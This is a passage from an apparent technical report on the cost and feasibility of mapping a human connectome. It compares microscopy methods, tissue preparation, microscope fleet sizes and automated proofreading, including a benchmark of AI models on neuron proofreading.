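One of its largest projects is a $33 million Harvard-led collaboration with Google Research and others to reconstruct 10 cubic millimeters of the mouse hippocampus. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, changes in NIH funding priorities seem to have affected the project in early 2025. As of September 2025, the technical work appeared to be continuing without NIH support.

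The Allen Institute leads another project, which received about $6.1 million in its first year. It plans to image up to 10 cubic millimeters in five years with two 91-beam electron microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 of these machines, at least twice the 20 microscopes in the Wellcome study. Scaling the Allen project's two machines from 10 cubic millimeters to the 500 of a mouse brain would give 100, so their estimate presumably assumes that the machines will run faster or more continuously than in that project.

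E11 Bio has tested barcoding on about a hundredth of a cubic millimeter of mouse hippocampus. Its barcodes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as it is with a conventional single-color method. A whole mouse brain is about 50,000 times larger than the sample.

In Britain, a 2024 grant described in Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* supports work on complete vertebrate brains, leading up to the mouse. Bock's laboratory imaged the FlyWire brain, but according to The Transmitter, his $19 million project will make smaller maps for researchers who lack the equipment, instead of attempting another giant connectome.

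Estimates of how long it would take to map a whole mouse brain vary widely. In April 2025, The New York Times (2025) reported that the work would take decades or centuries with the methods then available, and that scientists hoped to find ways to finish in a decade. Schons's five-year path relies on PATHFINDER, which came out the following month, and on expansion microscopy and barcoding, which nobody has yet used together on a whole mouse brain.

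### From cost per neuron to cost per cubic millimeter

The simplest way to estimate the price of a human connectome is to multiply 86 billion neurons by a cost per neuron:

| Cost per neuron | Human connectome |
|---|---|
| $100 (zebrafish, 2025) | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | $8.6 billion |

The lowest figure is similar to the cost of the Human Genome Project or the James Webb Space Telescope, which Schons puts at around $10 billion each. No project has come close to $1 per neuron, let alone $0.10.

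The cost per neuron fell 165-fold from the worm map to the zebrafish map, but this exaggerates the progress. The total cost of a map rose from about $5 million to at least $10 million, while the number of neurons grew more than 300-fold. Much of the cost of developing a method and setting up a laboratory is the same for a small brain as for a somewhat larger one, so the cost per neuron would be lower for the larger brain even without better methods.

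The average human neuron also comes with 49 times as much tissue to image, store and trace as the average fruit fly neuron. That average understates the figure for neurons outside the cerebellum, because most human neurons are small ones inside it. The other 17 billion occupy about 1.08 million cubic millimeters, or 16,000 neurons per cubic millimeter. This matches the density in the sample of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped. The MICrONS sample of mouse cortex has more than seven times as many neurons per cubic millimeter.

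Long neurons are also harder to trace correctly. Schons illustrates this with an error rate of 0.001 percent. If that means one error per 100,000 slices, and each slice is 30 nanometers thick, a neuron one millimeter long crosses about 33,000 slices and has a 72 percent chance of being traced without an error. A neuron one centimeter long crosses about 333,000 slices and has only a 4 percent chance.

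Cost per cubic millimeter avoids some of these problems. FlyWire's proofreaders covered about 600 cubic micrometers per hour (40 million ÷ 66,000 hours). Wellcome's estimate for the mouse implies 2,500 cubic micrometers per hour, about four times FlyWire's speed, even though it implies six times as many hours per neuron. Schons's figure for the mouse is 800 cubic micrometers per hour, which is close to FlyWire's. Imaging and storage costs also depend on volume.

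The next table applies each price per cubic millimeter to the 1.2 million cubic millimeters of a human brain. The last two columns are calculated.

| Basis | Cost | Volume | Cost per mm³ | Human brain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlyWire | $30 million | 0.04 mm³ | $750 million | $900 trillion |
| MICrONS | $100 million | 1 mm³ | $100 million | $120 trillion |
| Whole mouse, Wellcome study | $8 billion to $22 billion | 500 mm³ | $16 million to $44 million | $19 trillion to $53 trillion |
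| Harvard-led project, planned | $33 million | 10 mm³ | $3.3 million | $4 trillion |
| First mouse map, Schons | $200 million to $300 million | 500 mm³ | $400,000 to $600,000 | $480 billion to $720 billion |
| Later mouse maps, Schons | $50 million to $75 million | 500 mm³ | $100,000 to $150,000 | $120 billion to $180 billion |

Only FlyWire and MICrONS are completed work, and MICrONS is mostly uncorrected. The Harvard-led project's grant may not cover everything its partners spend.

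The estimate still depends on the choice of measure at the bottom of the table. Scaling up from a $70 million mouse map gives an estimate of $86 billion for a human brain by number of neurons, but $168 billion by volume.

Neither of Schons's mouse prices can be scaled directly to the human brain. His price for later maps leaves out most of the equipment, which would already have been bought for the first map, but a human project would need far more microscopes than a mouse project. His price for a first map includes the equipment, but also some setup costs that would not grow in proportion to the brain. If his mouse estimates are right, a human connectome at the same level of technology would probably cost between $120 billion and $720 billion. Lowering the cost to $8.6 billion would require a price of about $7,200 per cubic millimeter, at least 14 times lower than Schons expects even for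 later mouse maps.

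## Preparing and imaging a whole human brain

With existing types of electron microscope, imaging a human brain would take between 190,000 and 3.6 million microscope-years. Imaging expanded tissue with light microscopes might take between 10,000 and 20,000, and using X-rays might take a few thousand, but these lower estimates depend on combinations of methods that nobody has made work. Preserving and cutting the brain would take far less machine time, but researchers have done very little of it at this scale.

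### Preserving the brain

Brain tissue starts to break down soon after its blood supply stops, so in animal work researchers pump fixative through the blood vessels while they euthanize the animal. The best-documented recipe for expanding brain tissue enough to trace its wiring is LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics). Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025, *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue*) flushed an anesthetized mouse with salt solution for two minutes and with fixative for six. They then removed the brain and soaked it in more fixative for 8 to 12 hours.

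A human brain has 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, and the team probably couldn't start preserving it until the donor had been declared dead. Clots can form during that delay, and fixative delivered through blood vessels can't reach the tissue behind them, so some patches would probably be badly preserved. The cubic millimeter of human cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped doesn't show whether this problem can be solved, because surgeons removed it from a living patient.

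The team would also have to choose its imaging method before the donor died, because each method needs different chemicals. The LICONN fixative contains acrylamide, an ingredient of the expansion gel. Electron microscopy needs heavy-metal stains. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2025) reports that these stains can now penetrate a whole mouse brain evenly. A human brain is too thick for that and would probably have to be cut into slabs before staining.

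### Cutting without losing fibers

Electron microscopy needs slices 30 to 45 nanometers thick. An automated system called GridTape cuts more than 4,000 of them a day and collects them on a tape, but each covers only about a square millimeter. Other cutters have reliably produced slices of 3 by 3 millimeters. Even at that size, a human brain would make 3.3 billion slices:

1.2 million mm³ ÷ (9 mm² × 0.00004 mm) = 3.3 billion

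Reducing the number of slices to 30 million would require slices of 10 square centimeters, about 110 times as large as 9 mm² slices. Even with the smaller slices, cutting would not hold up the program. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 machines could cut up a human brain this way in 11.4 years, so about 460 could do it in five. The program would need around a hundred times as many microscopes. Damage is the bigger danger, since every lost or torn slice breaks the path of all the fibers that ran through it.

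Expansion microscopy needs far fewer cuts, because the microscope can focus at different depths inside a transparent gel. But it still needs some, since a human brain expanded 24-fold would be more than 3.5 meters long. In early 2025, Collins and colleagues wrote that there was no proper method for cutting such tissue, either before or after expansion.

Tavakoli and colleagues have since solved part of the problem. They imaged the top layer of the gel, sliced most of that layer off, and imaged the next one. Each cut fell within tissue they had already imaged, so the two sets of images overlapped and no fiber was lost. They repeated this 12 times and followed neurons through a depth of 205 micrometers.

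This works only after expansion, so the team still has to make the first cuts blind. Those cuts divide the brain into pieces small enough for chemicals to soak through. Zanichelli and colleagues report that samples one millimeter thick routinely give good results, but clean slices of this thickness get harder to cut as brains get bigger. If the team cut the brain into one-millimeter cubes, an axon running straight for 10 centimeters would cross about 100 cuts. If software rejoined 99.9 percent of fibers correctly at each cut, 90 percent of such axons would come through intact, compared with 37 percent if it rejoined 99 percent correctly.

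### Expanding and staining the pieces

After cutting the tissue, technicians attach chemical anchors to its proteins (three hours), soak it in gel solution and let the gel set (about two and a half hours), and heat it to 95 °C so that it will swell evenly (100 minutes). They then expand it in water, label chosen proteins with antibodies overnight, and add two more gels, the second of which swells the tissue further. A similar recipe takes four to five days from fixing the tissue to imaging it, and most of that time is spent waiting.

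These times are for slices 50 micrometers thick. Tavakoli and colleagues also expanded 300-micrometer slices, which needed four hours of heating and ten times the concentration of anchoring chemicals. They expect thicker samples to work too, but plans for a human brain tend to assume one-millimeter blocks, more than three times as thick as any sample they tried.

The amount of labor depends heavily on how thick each piece is. All figures in the next table are calculated, assuming that each piece covers one square millimeter and takes 1.5 hours of hands-on work, and that a person-year is 2,000 hours and costs $150,000.

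| Thickness | Pieces | Person-years | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 micrometers | 24 million | 18,000 | $2.7 billion |
| 300 micrometers | 4 million | 3,000 | $450 million |
| 1 millimeter | 1.2 million | 900 | $135 million |

Robots or wider slices would reduce all three totals. With one-millimeter blocks and a five-year schedule, the laboratory would start about 660 blocks a day and have about 3,300 in preparation at any time.

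Consistency may be harder to achieve than speed. LICONN expanded tissue by an average factor of 15.4, with a standard deviation of 1.7 across four samples. Neighboring blocks could therefore differ in width by a tenth or more, and software would have to stretch them to fit. Results also depended on the batch of one ingredient, sodium acrylate, so a bad batch could ruin thousands of blocks. Tavakoli and colleagues typically stored their fixed slices for up to three months, but some pieces of a human brain would have to be stored for years.

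The team may not be able to add a forgotten stain later, because some imaging methods grind away or dissolve each layer after recording it. Electron microscopy's stains are also hard to combine with any molecular labels. Expanded gels can survive imaging and take new antibodies, so it would make sense to keep them until the emulation works. At 16-fold linear expansion, the whole brain would fill about 5 cubic meters. But the heating used to prepare the gels destroys the sites where some antibodies attach, and if the missing stain relied on one of those antibodies, the program would need another brain.

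### How many microscopes

The number of microscopes is

microscopes = tissue volume × expansion³ ÷ (imaging speed × years allowed)

where expansion is how many times longer the tissue becomes in each direction, and speed is the volume of expanded tissue that one microscope covers in a year. For electron microscopy, the expansion factor is 1.

Imaging work grows with the cube of the expansion factor, so expanding tissue 16-fold instead of 11-fold triples the work, and expanding it 24-fold instead of 11-fold multiplies the work by ten. Even among LICONN's samples, one that expanded 17.1-fold would take almost twice as long to image as one that expanded 13.8-fold.

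### Electron microscopy

The usual estimate of 190,000 microscope-years comes from a mouse scan that nobody has done. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that 20 microscopes, each scanning with 91 electron beams at once, could image a mouse brain in about four years. That is 80 microscope-years for 500 cubic millimeters, or 6.25 cubic millimeters per microscope per year:

1.2 million mm³ ÷ 6.25 mm³ per year = 192,000 microscope-years

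This assumes each microscope averages 200 million voxels per second around the clock, the top of the range Zanichelli and colleagues consider realistic. The total doubles at 100 million, the bottom of the range. They also estimate 40 to 50 microscopes for five years, which implies 480,000 to 600,000 microscope-years for a human brain.

Completed scans have been even slower. Shapson-Coe and colleagues took 326 days to image their cubic millimeter with a 61-beam microscope. At that rate, the whole brain would take 1.05 million microscope-years. They used smaller voxels, at 4 by 4 by 33 nanometers, and averaged about 67 million per second. The planned scan would be about five and a half times as fast per cubic millimeter because it would image three times as many voxels per second and each voxel would be larger.

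Imaging could be faster even without more beams. A 91-beam microscope can record up to 3.6 billion voxels per second in bursts, so an average of 200 million is under 6 percent of its top speed. Sample changes and downtime account for much of the difference.

The 61-beam microscope cost about $4 million. Scanning a human brain in five years would take 38,400 of the 91-beam models, which would cost $154 billion in total if each has the same price as the 61-beam model. Maintaining a microscope for three to five years costs about as much as buying it.

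Simpler electron microscopes might be cheaper overall. In 2020 a team imaged a cubic millimeter in six months with six modified transmission microscopes, which pass the beam through the slice and cost $250,000 each. At that speed, a human brain would take 3.6 million microscope-years. A newer design costs $500,000 and steers its beam across nine image tiles before the slice has to move. Collins and colleagues estimate that this design would need 333,333 microscope-years for a human brain, but they assume that it runs almost without stopping. Its designers project that four of these microscopes, running 65 percent of the time, could image a cubic millimeter in 37 days, or a whole brain in 486,000 microscope-years. A five-year scan would then need 97,000 microscopes costing $49 billion, a third of the price of the multi-beam fleet. Both designs are conversions of an older commercial model,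 and the 2020 team bought theirs secondhand, so a program that needed tens of thousands would have to find a manufacturer.

### Expansion microscopy

Light-sheet microscopes illuminate a thin plane of tissue and photograph all of it at once. Dalrymple's estimate of 600,000 of them, worked out in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, starts from a brain and spinal cord of 1,400 cubic centimeters. Expanded 11-fold, this becomes 1.9 cubic meters. He assumes that a microscope covers 10,000 cubic micrometers per second:

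1.9 × 10¹⁸ µm³ ÷ 10⁴ µm³ per second = 1.9 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 6 million years

Spread over ten years, that takes 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

Dalrymple's assumed imaging speed looks much too low. Tavakoli and colleagues imaged 4.2 billion cubic micrometers of expanded tissue in 6.5 hours, or about 180,000 per second, which is 18 times his figure. They used an ordinary spinning-disk confocal microscope, which scans about 300 points at once, and had not optimized it for speed. *Light sheet theta microscopy for rapid high-resolution imaging of large biological samples* describes a light-sheet system that imaged an expanded slice of mouse brain measuring 33 by 19 by 1 millimeters in about 22 hours. Its speed was 8 million cubic micrometers per second, 800 times Dalrymple's figure, but only some of the neurons in the slice were labeled, and tracing every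 neuron would require finer detail.

LICONN's resolution of about 20 nanometers sideways and 50 in depth is sufficient, but it expands tissue about 16-fold instead of 11-fold. The 6.5-hour session covered 0.001 cubic millimeters of original tissue. At that rate, one microscope would cover 1.35 cubic millimeters per year, and a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. A one-millimeter block would take less than a week to prepare and nine months to image on one microscope.

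ExA-SPIM, a light-sheet system from the Allen Institute, records 946 million voxels per second, 56 times LICONN's 17 million. It costs $175,000 to $250,000 per microscope and has imaged whole mouse brains, expanded threefold, in 24 hours per color. If it could record LICONN's small voxels at the same rate, imaging a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years. Scanning the brain in one year would then require $2.8 billion to $4 billion worth of microscopes, and scanning it in five years would require $560 million to $800 million worth.

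Nobody has shown that this is possible. ExA-SPIM is fast because its lens captures a very wide area at once, and lenses that resolve finer detail generally capture a smaller one. After fourfold expansion, ExA-SPIM's resolution is only 250 nanometers sideways and 750 in depth. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a custom lens now in development should reach 50 to 150 nanometers sideways with 3- to 12-fold expansion, but that is still at least two and a half times too coarse.

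The alternative is to keep the lens and expand the tissue more. At 50-fold, the existing ExA-SPIM would resolve about 20 by 60 nanometers, close to LICONN. The brain would swell to 150 cubic meters:

1,200 cm³ × 50³ ÷ 50 cm³ per day = 3 million days, or about 8,200 microscope-years

Some laboratories have expanded samples 40-fold or more, but Zanichelli and colleagues list doing this evenly in adult mouse brain as future work. Fifty-fold expansion also spreads the fluorescent dye through 125,000 times the original volume. Unless chemists can make the labels much brighter, the microscope would need longer exposures and would image more slowly.

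Collins and colleagues also consider other pairings of microscope and expansion factor. With 24-fold expansion, two existing light-sheet designs would need 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years. A third design would need 11,363, because its sharper lens requires only 4.5-fold expansion. That lens can image only a short distance into the gel, so ultraviolet light dissolves each layer after it is imaged, and the layer can't be stained again. The design's inventors imaged a mouse olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first processes smells, in ten days. But they expanded the tissue only twofold, which was enough to follow axons but not some dendrites and synapses.

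Collins and colleagues think that a human connectome by expansion microscopy might be feasible in 25 to 50 years, and that one by electron microscopy is unlikely for a very long time. But they base their comparisons on $100 million of microscopes, which buys 333 of the third design, and those would take 34 years to finish. A crash program could buy 2,300 for about $680 million and finish in five years, if 4.5-fold expansion turned out to be enough.

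### X-rays

A synchrotron is a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays and feeds them to experimental stations called beamlines. X-rays pass through thick samples, so a beamline can image a large piece of tissue from many angles without slicing it thinly. When a beamline images at high speed, its voxels are about 300 nanometers across. Dalrymple would first expand the tissue 11-fold in each dimension, so that each voxel spans about 27 nanometers of the original tissue.

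He starts from ten minutes per cubic millimeter and assumes research will make imaging ten times as fast. That gives about 3,000 beamline-years, or 300 beamlines running for ten years. At $10 million each, the beamlines would cost $3 billion.

The assumed tenfold speedup may already have happened. Zanichelli and colleagues report that SYNAPSE, a collaboration of about ten synchrotrons in the Asia-Pacific region, has reached one cubic millimeter per minute. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (Collins 2026) gives half that speed as the current maximum, which would double Dalrymple's total to $6 billion. SYNAPSE aims to reach 12 cubic millimeters per minute, at which speed about 25 beamlines would be enough. However, SYNAPSE is mapping the distribution of cells and long-range fibers in unexpanded tissue and has no plans to resolve synapses.

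The resolution is a bigger problem for the $3 billion estimate. Collins thinks that tracing neurons requires equal-sided voxels of 10 to 20 nanometers, which would take about 20-fold expansion. Under the formula, that multiplies the work by six:

1.2 million mm³ × 20³ ÷ 1 mm³ per minute = 9.6 billion minutes, or about 18,000 beamline-years

Doing this in ten years would take 1,800 beamlines, which would cost $18 billion at $10 million each. That price covers only the beamlines, and the program would probably have to build new accelerators to supply that many.

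Collins took what appear to be the first X-ray images of cells in expanded tissue, using a $20,000 grant and a laboratory X-ray machine. Contractors expanded a piece of mouse cortex 18-fold and stained it with gold, but it shrank to about 8-fold. The images show cell bodies but no finer structures, because some of the gold settled in the wrong places. The gold also penetrated only a few hundred micrometers into the gel.

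A synchrotron beam is far more intense and would destroy the gel unless the tissue were frozen. Nobody has shown that freezing gives enough protection, and gold may make the heating worse because it absorbs X-rays strongly. The estimate of 300 beamlines is therefore for a method that has not yet imaged an axon. X-ray imaging can also distinguish few molecular labels, which is why Dalrymple treats this plan as the lucky case.

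### The methods compared

The table shows the equipment needed to image a human brain once in five years, about as long as the instruments last. It excludes maintenance, staff, buildings and tissue preparation. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Method | Basis for the speed | Microscope-years | Price each | Equipment for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified transmission electron microscope | Measured on 1 mm³ | 3.6 million | $250,000 | $180 billion |
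| 61-beam electron microscope | Measured on 1 mm³ | 1.05 million | $4 million | $840 billion |
| Beam-steering electron microscope | Projected | 486,000 | $500,000 | $49 billion |
| 91-beam electron microscope | Planned mouse scan | 190,000 | $4 million (assumed) | $150 billion |
| Light sheet, 11-fold expansion | Dalrymple's assumption | 6 million | $200,000 | $240 billion |
| LICONN, 16-fold | Measured on 0.001 mm³ | 900,000 | $200,000 (assumed) | $36 billion |
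| Light sheet, 24-fold | Untested combination | 373,000 | $104,000 | $7.8 billion |
| LICONN tissue at ExA-SPIM's speed | Untested combination | 16,000 | $250,000 | $800 million |
| Gel-dissolving light sheet, 4.5-fold | Untested at this expansion | 11,400 | $300,000 | $680 million |
| Synchrotron, 11-fold | Untested on expanded tissue | 3,000 | $10 million | $6 billion |
| Synchrotron, 20-fold | Untested on expanded tissue | 18,000 | $10 million | $36 billion |

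Dalrymple's light-sheet microscopes and beamlines cost twice as much in this report as in his own estimates because he spreads the work over ten years and does not replace any equipment. LICONN is the cheapest method with a measured speed, at $36 billion, though its sample was a thousandth the size of the one imaged by electron microscopy. The estimates below $1 billion require a method that captures as much detail as LICONN at more than 50 times its speed.

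### Repeated staining

Every total in the table is for one imaging pass. LICONN uses three colors to image the tissue's structure and two labeled proteins in the same pass. To see more proteins, technicians have to wash out the antibodies, add new ones and image the tissue again. The 30 labels in Freeman's plan would take 15 passes, which would raise the microscope bill from $800 million to $12 billion at ExA-SPIM's speed, and from $36 billion to $540 billion at LICONN's. Microscopes that record one color at a time would raise the bill further.

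Laboratories have used this many labels in small samples. One group imaged more than 20 proteins in the same piece of mouse brain and aligned the images from different rounds to within 25 to 39 nanometers. That is precise enough to assign most proteins to the right synapse, but coarser than LICONN's sideways resolution.

Software could replace some of the rounds. Tavakoli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the locations of two synaptic proteins from the structural image alone. It located excitatory synapses, which make the receiving neuron more likely to fire, with an accuracy score above 0.9 out of 1. The team did not try it on inhibitory synapses, which are harder to see in the structural image. The crash program could also label a full set of proteins in samples from each brain region and infer their locations in the rest of the brain, if those proteins turned out to be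 predictable.

### Whether microscopes would get cheaper

Manufactured goods often get cheaper by a steady percentage each time total production doubles. The participants in Dalrymple's dialogue suggest that each doubling might cut the price of a microscope to 80 percent of what it was. The price of the nth unit would then be

price of unit n = price of first unit × 0.8^(log₂ n)

Going from one microscope to 600,000 takes about 19 doublings, after which a new one would cost 1.4 percent as much as the first. The average price of all 600,000 would be about 2 percent of the first one's, and Dalrymple's $120 billion would fall to $2.4 billion.

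But $200,000 is not the price of the first light-sheet microscope ever made. Manufacturers have already worked through the early doublings, and the current price reflects them. The saving depends heavily on how many similar microscopes they have already sold:

| Similar microscopes already made | Average price of the next 600,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% of today's | $2.4 billion |
| 1,000 | 19% | $22 billion |
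| 10,000 | 37% | $45 billion |

A smaller fleet would save less. If manufacturers had already made 1,000 microscopes, the next 3,200 would cost an average of 76 percent of today's price, which would lower the cost of the ExA-SPIM option from $800 million to about $610 million.

Even these savings may not appear. Cameras and lasers sell to many other industries, so one more customer would barely add to their total production. A sudden order for tens of thousands of specialized lenses could raise prices, at least until suppliers built new factories. Synchrotron beamlines are large custom installations, and building a few hundred would double their total production only a few times.

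Faster microscopes could save more than cheaper ones. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026) plot the speed of brain-mapping methods over recent years and find rapid exponential growth, although the methods differ in resolution and in what they record. They point out that fixed tissue can be divided among as many machines as a laboratory has, whereas recording from a living brain can't be split up this way. The scale of recordings from living brains doubles only about every seven years.

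This is a reason for a crash program not to order all its microscopes at once. The dialogue's participants would begin with six and move up to 60, 600 and 6,000 as each stage succeeded on larger samples. If each doubling in the number built cut the price per microscope to 80 percent of what it was, each tenfold step would roughly halve it. Each step would also let engineers change the design, and a design twice as fast would halve the number of microscopes still to be built.

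## Tracing the neurons and correcting the errors

At the fastest published rate, checking and correcting a map of the human brain would take about 9 million person-years and cost $600 billion to $1.9 trillion in wages. That cost is higher than any published estimate for the entire program. A mouse brain is 2,400 times smaller, so a large research budget could cover the same work with the same tools.

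### How software traces neurons

Microscopes produce millions of separate image tiles. Software stitches the tiles together and lines up each slice with the next, so that a fiber continues at the same place in both. A neural network then estimates how likely neighboring voxels are to belong to the same cell. These estimates, called affinities, are high inside a fiber and low across the membrane between two cells.

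A clustering program groups voxels with high affinities into small fragments, called supervoxels, and joins these into larger objects. Each object should be one complete neuron, but the program makes two kinds of error. A split leaves one neuron in several pieces, and a merge puts parts of two or more neurons in one object. Making the program more cautious about joining fragments reduces merges but increases splits.

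Merges are more serious errors than splits. Ko, Jeong and Wang (2026), in *ContactCut*, note that a single merge can corrupt the shape and connections of several neurons at once. Merges are also harder to fix, because a proofreader has to find the right surface along which to divide a three-dimensional object, whereas repairing a split only requires deciding whether two fragments belong together.

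Merges also compound. Suppose they join pairs of neurons at random, with m merges per neuron. By a standard result about random networks, most of the resulting clumps stay small as long as m is below one half. Above that, a share s of all neurons fuses into a single giant object, where

s = 1 − e^(−2ms)

At one merge per neuron, s is about 0.8, so about 80 percent of the brain would become one useless tangle. Real merges join neighbors rather than random pairs, which probably raises the threshold somewhat.

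### Why long fibers are so hard to trace

If the software has a chance p of making an error at each slice, and the errors are independent, its chance of following a fiber correctly through n slices is

P = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

With 30-nanometer slices and one error per 100,000 slices, the software would go 3 millimeters between errors on average. An axon 10 centimeters long crosses 3.3 million slices, so it would have about 33 errors, and the chance of having none would be about 3 in a quadrillion. To trace 90 percent of such axons perfectly, the software would need an error rate of

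p = 0.105 ÷ 3.3 million, or about one error per 32 million slices

That is roughly 300 times lower.

Real errors cluster where fibers are thin, membranes are faint or tissue is missing. Because slices were lost, the MICrONS team had to divide its cubic millimeter of mouse cortex into parts and reconstruct them separately (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*). As of October 2025, nobody had traced neurons through a full millimeter of sliced tissue in all three dimensions (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025, *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*). A human brain contains 1.2 million cubic millimeters of tissue.

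### Proofreading by hand

Proofreaders made about three million edits to the FlyWire map, or about 22 per neuron. The work took 33 person-years, so each edit took about 80 seconds on average, including time spent looking for errors.

Mouse neurons need far more correction than fly neurons. Park and colleagues report that the MICrONS team made more than a million edits to produce about 1,500 proofread cells. That is at least 670 edits per cell, or 30 times as many as a fly neuron needs. This helps explain why a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes to proofread, while a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

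For human neurons, the only large sample is the cubic millimeter of cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues mapped in 2024, where experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each cell. At that rate, a whole brain would take

86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours = 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years

The true figure could be higher or lower. Most human neurons are small cells in the cerebellum, which should be quicker to correct. But the sample was a slab only 170 micrometers thick, so the neurons' long branches had mostly been cut off, and complete neurons would take longer.

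### PATHFINDER

Most tracing software decides whether to join two fragments based on the images where they touch. PATHFINDER, the program from Google Research, also uses the shape of the neuron that would result. It segments the images into fragments, lists plausible ways to combine them, and scores each combination with a neural network. Schons explains that this network learned the branching patterns, curves and proportions of real neurons from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. The program rejects any join that would produce a shape no neuron has.

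PATHFINDER's developers tested it on all the axons in a volume of mouse cortex, where it made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier software. This test is the source of the estimate that PATHFINDER speeds up proofreading 84-fold, from 800 to 67,200 cubic micrometers per hour.

A later figure from the same company is consistent with this speed. Google Research's MoGen program generates artificial neuron shapes as extra training data. Adding them reduced reconstruction errors by 4.4 percent, which the company says would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a mouse brain. That implies a total of about 3,600 person-years (157 ÷ 0.044), close to the 3,700 calculated from PATHFINDER's speed and the volume of a mouse brain. Because both figures come from the same group, their agreement shows only that the group's estimates are consistent.

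For a human brain, the calculation is

1.2 × 10¹⁵ µm³ ÷ 67,200 µm³ per hour = 18 billion hours, or 9 million person-years

Finishing in five years would take 1.8 million full-time proofreaders. The table compares this with the older rates. All its totals are calculated, assuming 2,000 working hours per year and the same wage range as for the mouse, $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year.

| Basis | Hours | Person-years | Wages |
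|---|---|---|---|
| 800 µm³ per hour | 1.5 trillion | 750 million | $53 trillion to $160 trillion |
| 3.5 hours per neuron | 300 billion | 150 million | $11 trillion to $32 trillion |
| PATHFINDER, 67,200 µm³ per hour | 18 billion | 9 million | $630 billion to $1.9 trillion |

At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a human neuron would take about 12 minutes. Keeping the total cost of proofreading under $10 billion would allow only 4 to 12 seconds per neuron, so the software would have to cut proofreading time by another factor of 60 to 190.

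Even 12 minutes may be optimistic. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the 84-fold gain as conditional on further validation and on the method working beyond its test data. That data came from an electron microscope, but the cheapest ways to image a human brain use light microscopes and expanded tissue. The program would have to retrain PATHFINDER on light-microscope images and measure its speed again. Human axons can also be far longer than anything in a small block of mouse cortex.

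### Automating the proofreaders' work

Several groups have tried to automate more of the checking. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes software trained on past corrections to the map of a male fly's nervous system to propose new ones. The software provided 90 percent of the value of a guided proofreading workflow and cost 80 percent less. *Probe-EM* (2026) describes a system that checks possible splits without special training. The system reduced manual proofreading time by a third on one dataset.

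These savings probably overlap with PATHFINDER's, because all three programs are likely to deal with the easiest errors first. But even if the savings multiplied in full, proofreading a human brain would still cost about $80 billion to $250 billion:

$630 billion to $1.9 trillion × 0.2 × 0.67 = $84 billion to $250 billion

Larger savings would require software that can replace human judgment in almost every case. The best evidence on this comes from *ConnectomeBench2* (Brown, Farkas and colleagues, 2026), which collected 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue. It trained a neural network on both the microscope images and the three-dimensional shapes of the fragments. The network matched human accuracy at correcting splits and at identifying merges.

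The network's confidence was also a good predictor of how often it was right, at least on tissue similar to its training data. A program could therefore save money by accepting the confident answers automatically and sending only the doubtful ones to people. Both the accuracy and the confidence estimates got worse on unfamiliar tissue, but Brown and colleagues found that they could predict where this would happen by measuring how much the new data differed from the training data.

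General-purpose AI models are worse at this task so far. *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images from the same collection, asking whether two fragments belonged together or whether one object wrongly contained two cells. Under its scoring, guessing would get 50 percent.

| Model | Tissue | Splits | Merges |
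|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, no examples | Mouse and fly | 63–73% | 57–68% |
| The same models, four examples | Mouse and fly | 66–76% | 62–68% |
| Best small open model, trained on the full collection | All four species | 95% | 91% |
| Best small open models, trained on mouse and fly only | Human | 83% | 77% |

The small open models are also general-purpose models that can read text and images. They did little better than chance before they were trained on proofreading decisions, and about as well as networks built for the task afterward. The specialized networks are cheaper to run, but on merges in human tissue that neither had been trained on, the best open model scored 77 percent and the best specialized network 67 percent.

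The test probably understates how well AI agents could proofread. Each model saw a few fixed images and had to answer in one word or letter. A human proofreader can scroll through the surrounding tissue, rotate the neuron and follow a suspicious branch to its end. An agent with the same tools might do much better, and newer models might score higher even without them. The test also provides little evidence about human tissue, since only 60 of the tens of thousands of merge questions in the full test set come from human samples.

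Even 95 percent accuracy is low for this job. If a mouse neuron needs 670 edits and the software gets 95 percent of them right, about 33 errors remain. False alarms are another problem, because most places in a map are correct. Suppose 1 in 100 of the sites the software checks contains an error, and it classifies 95 percent of both good and bad sites correctly. Out of 10,000 sites, it would flag 95 of the 100 errors but also 495 correct sites, so acting on every flag would do more harm than good.

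If each of the 17 billion human neurons outside the cerebellum needed 670 edits, the models would have to make about 11 trillion edits. At a hypothetical tenth of a cent per edit, running them would add about $11 billion to the cost, not counting checks that find no error. It would therefore make sense to use small, cheap networks for most of the decisions and larger models for the difficult ones.

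### Finding a merge is easier than fixing it

Software can identify merges with human-level accuracy, but Ko and colleagues write that nobody has shown comparable performance at correcting them. Their own results from November 2026 show a large gap.

The program, ContactCut, starts with a location where someone has already identified a merge. It lists the places within 500 nanometers where two supervoxels touch. For each one, it assigns the two supervoxels to different neurons and finds the smallest cut that divides the rest of the object between them, which usually runs through narrow contacts. It then chooses among these divisions, preferring those with a small cut and two substantial pieces.

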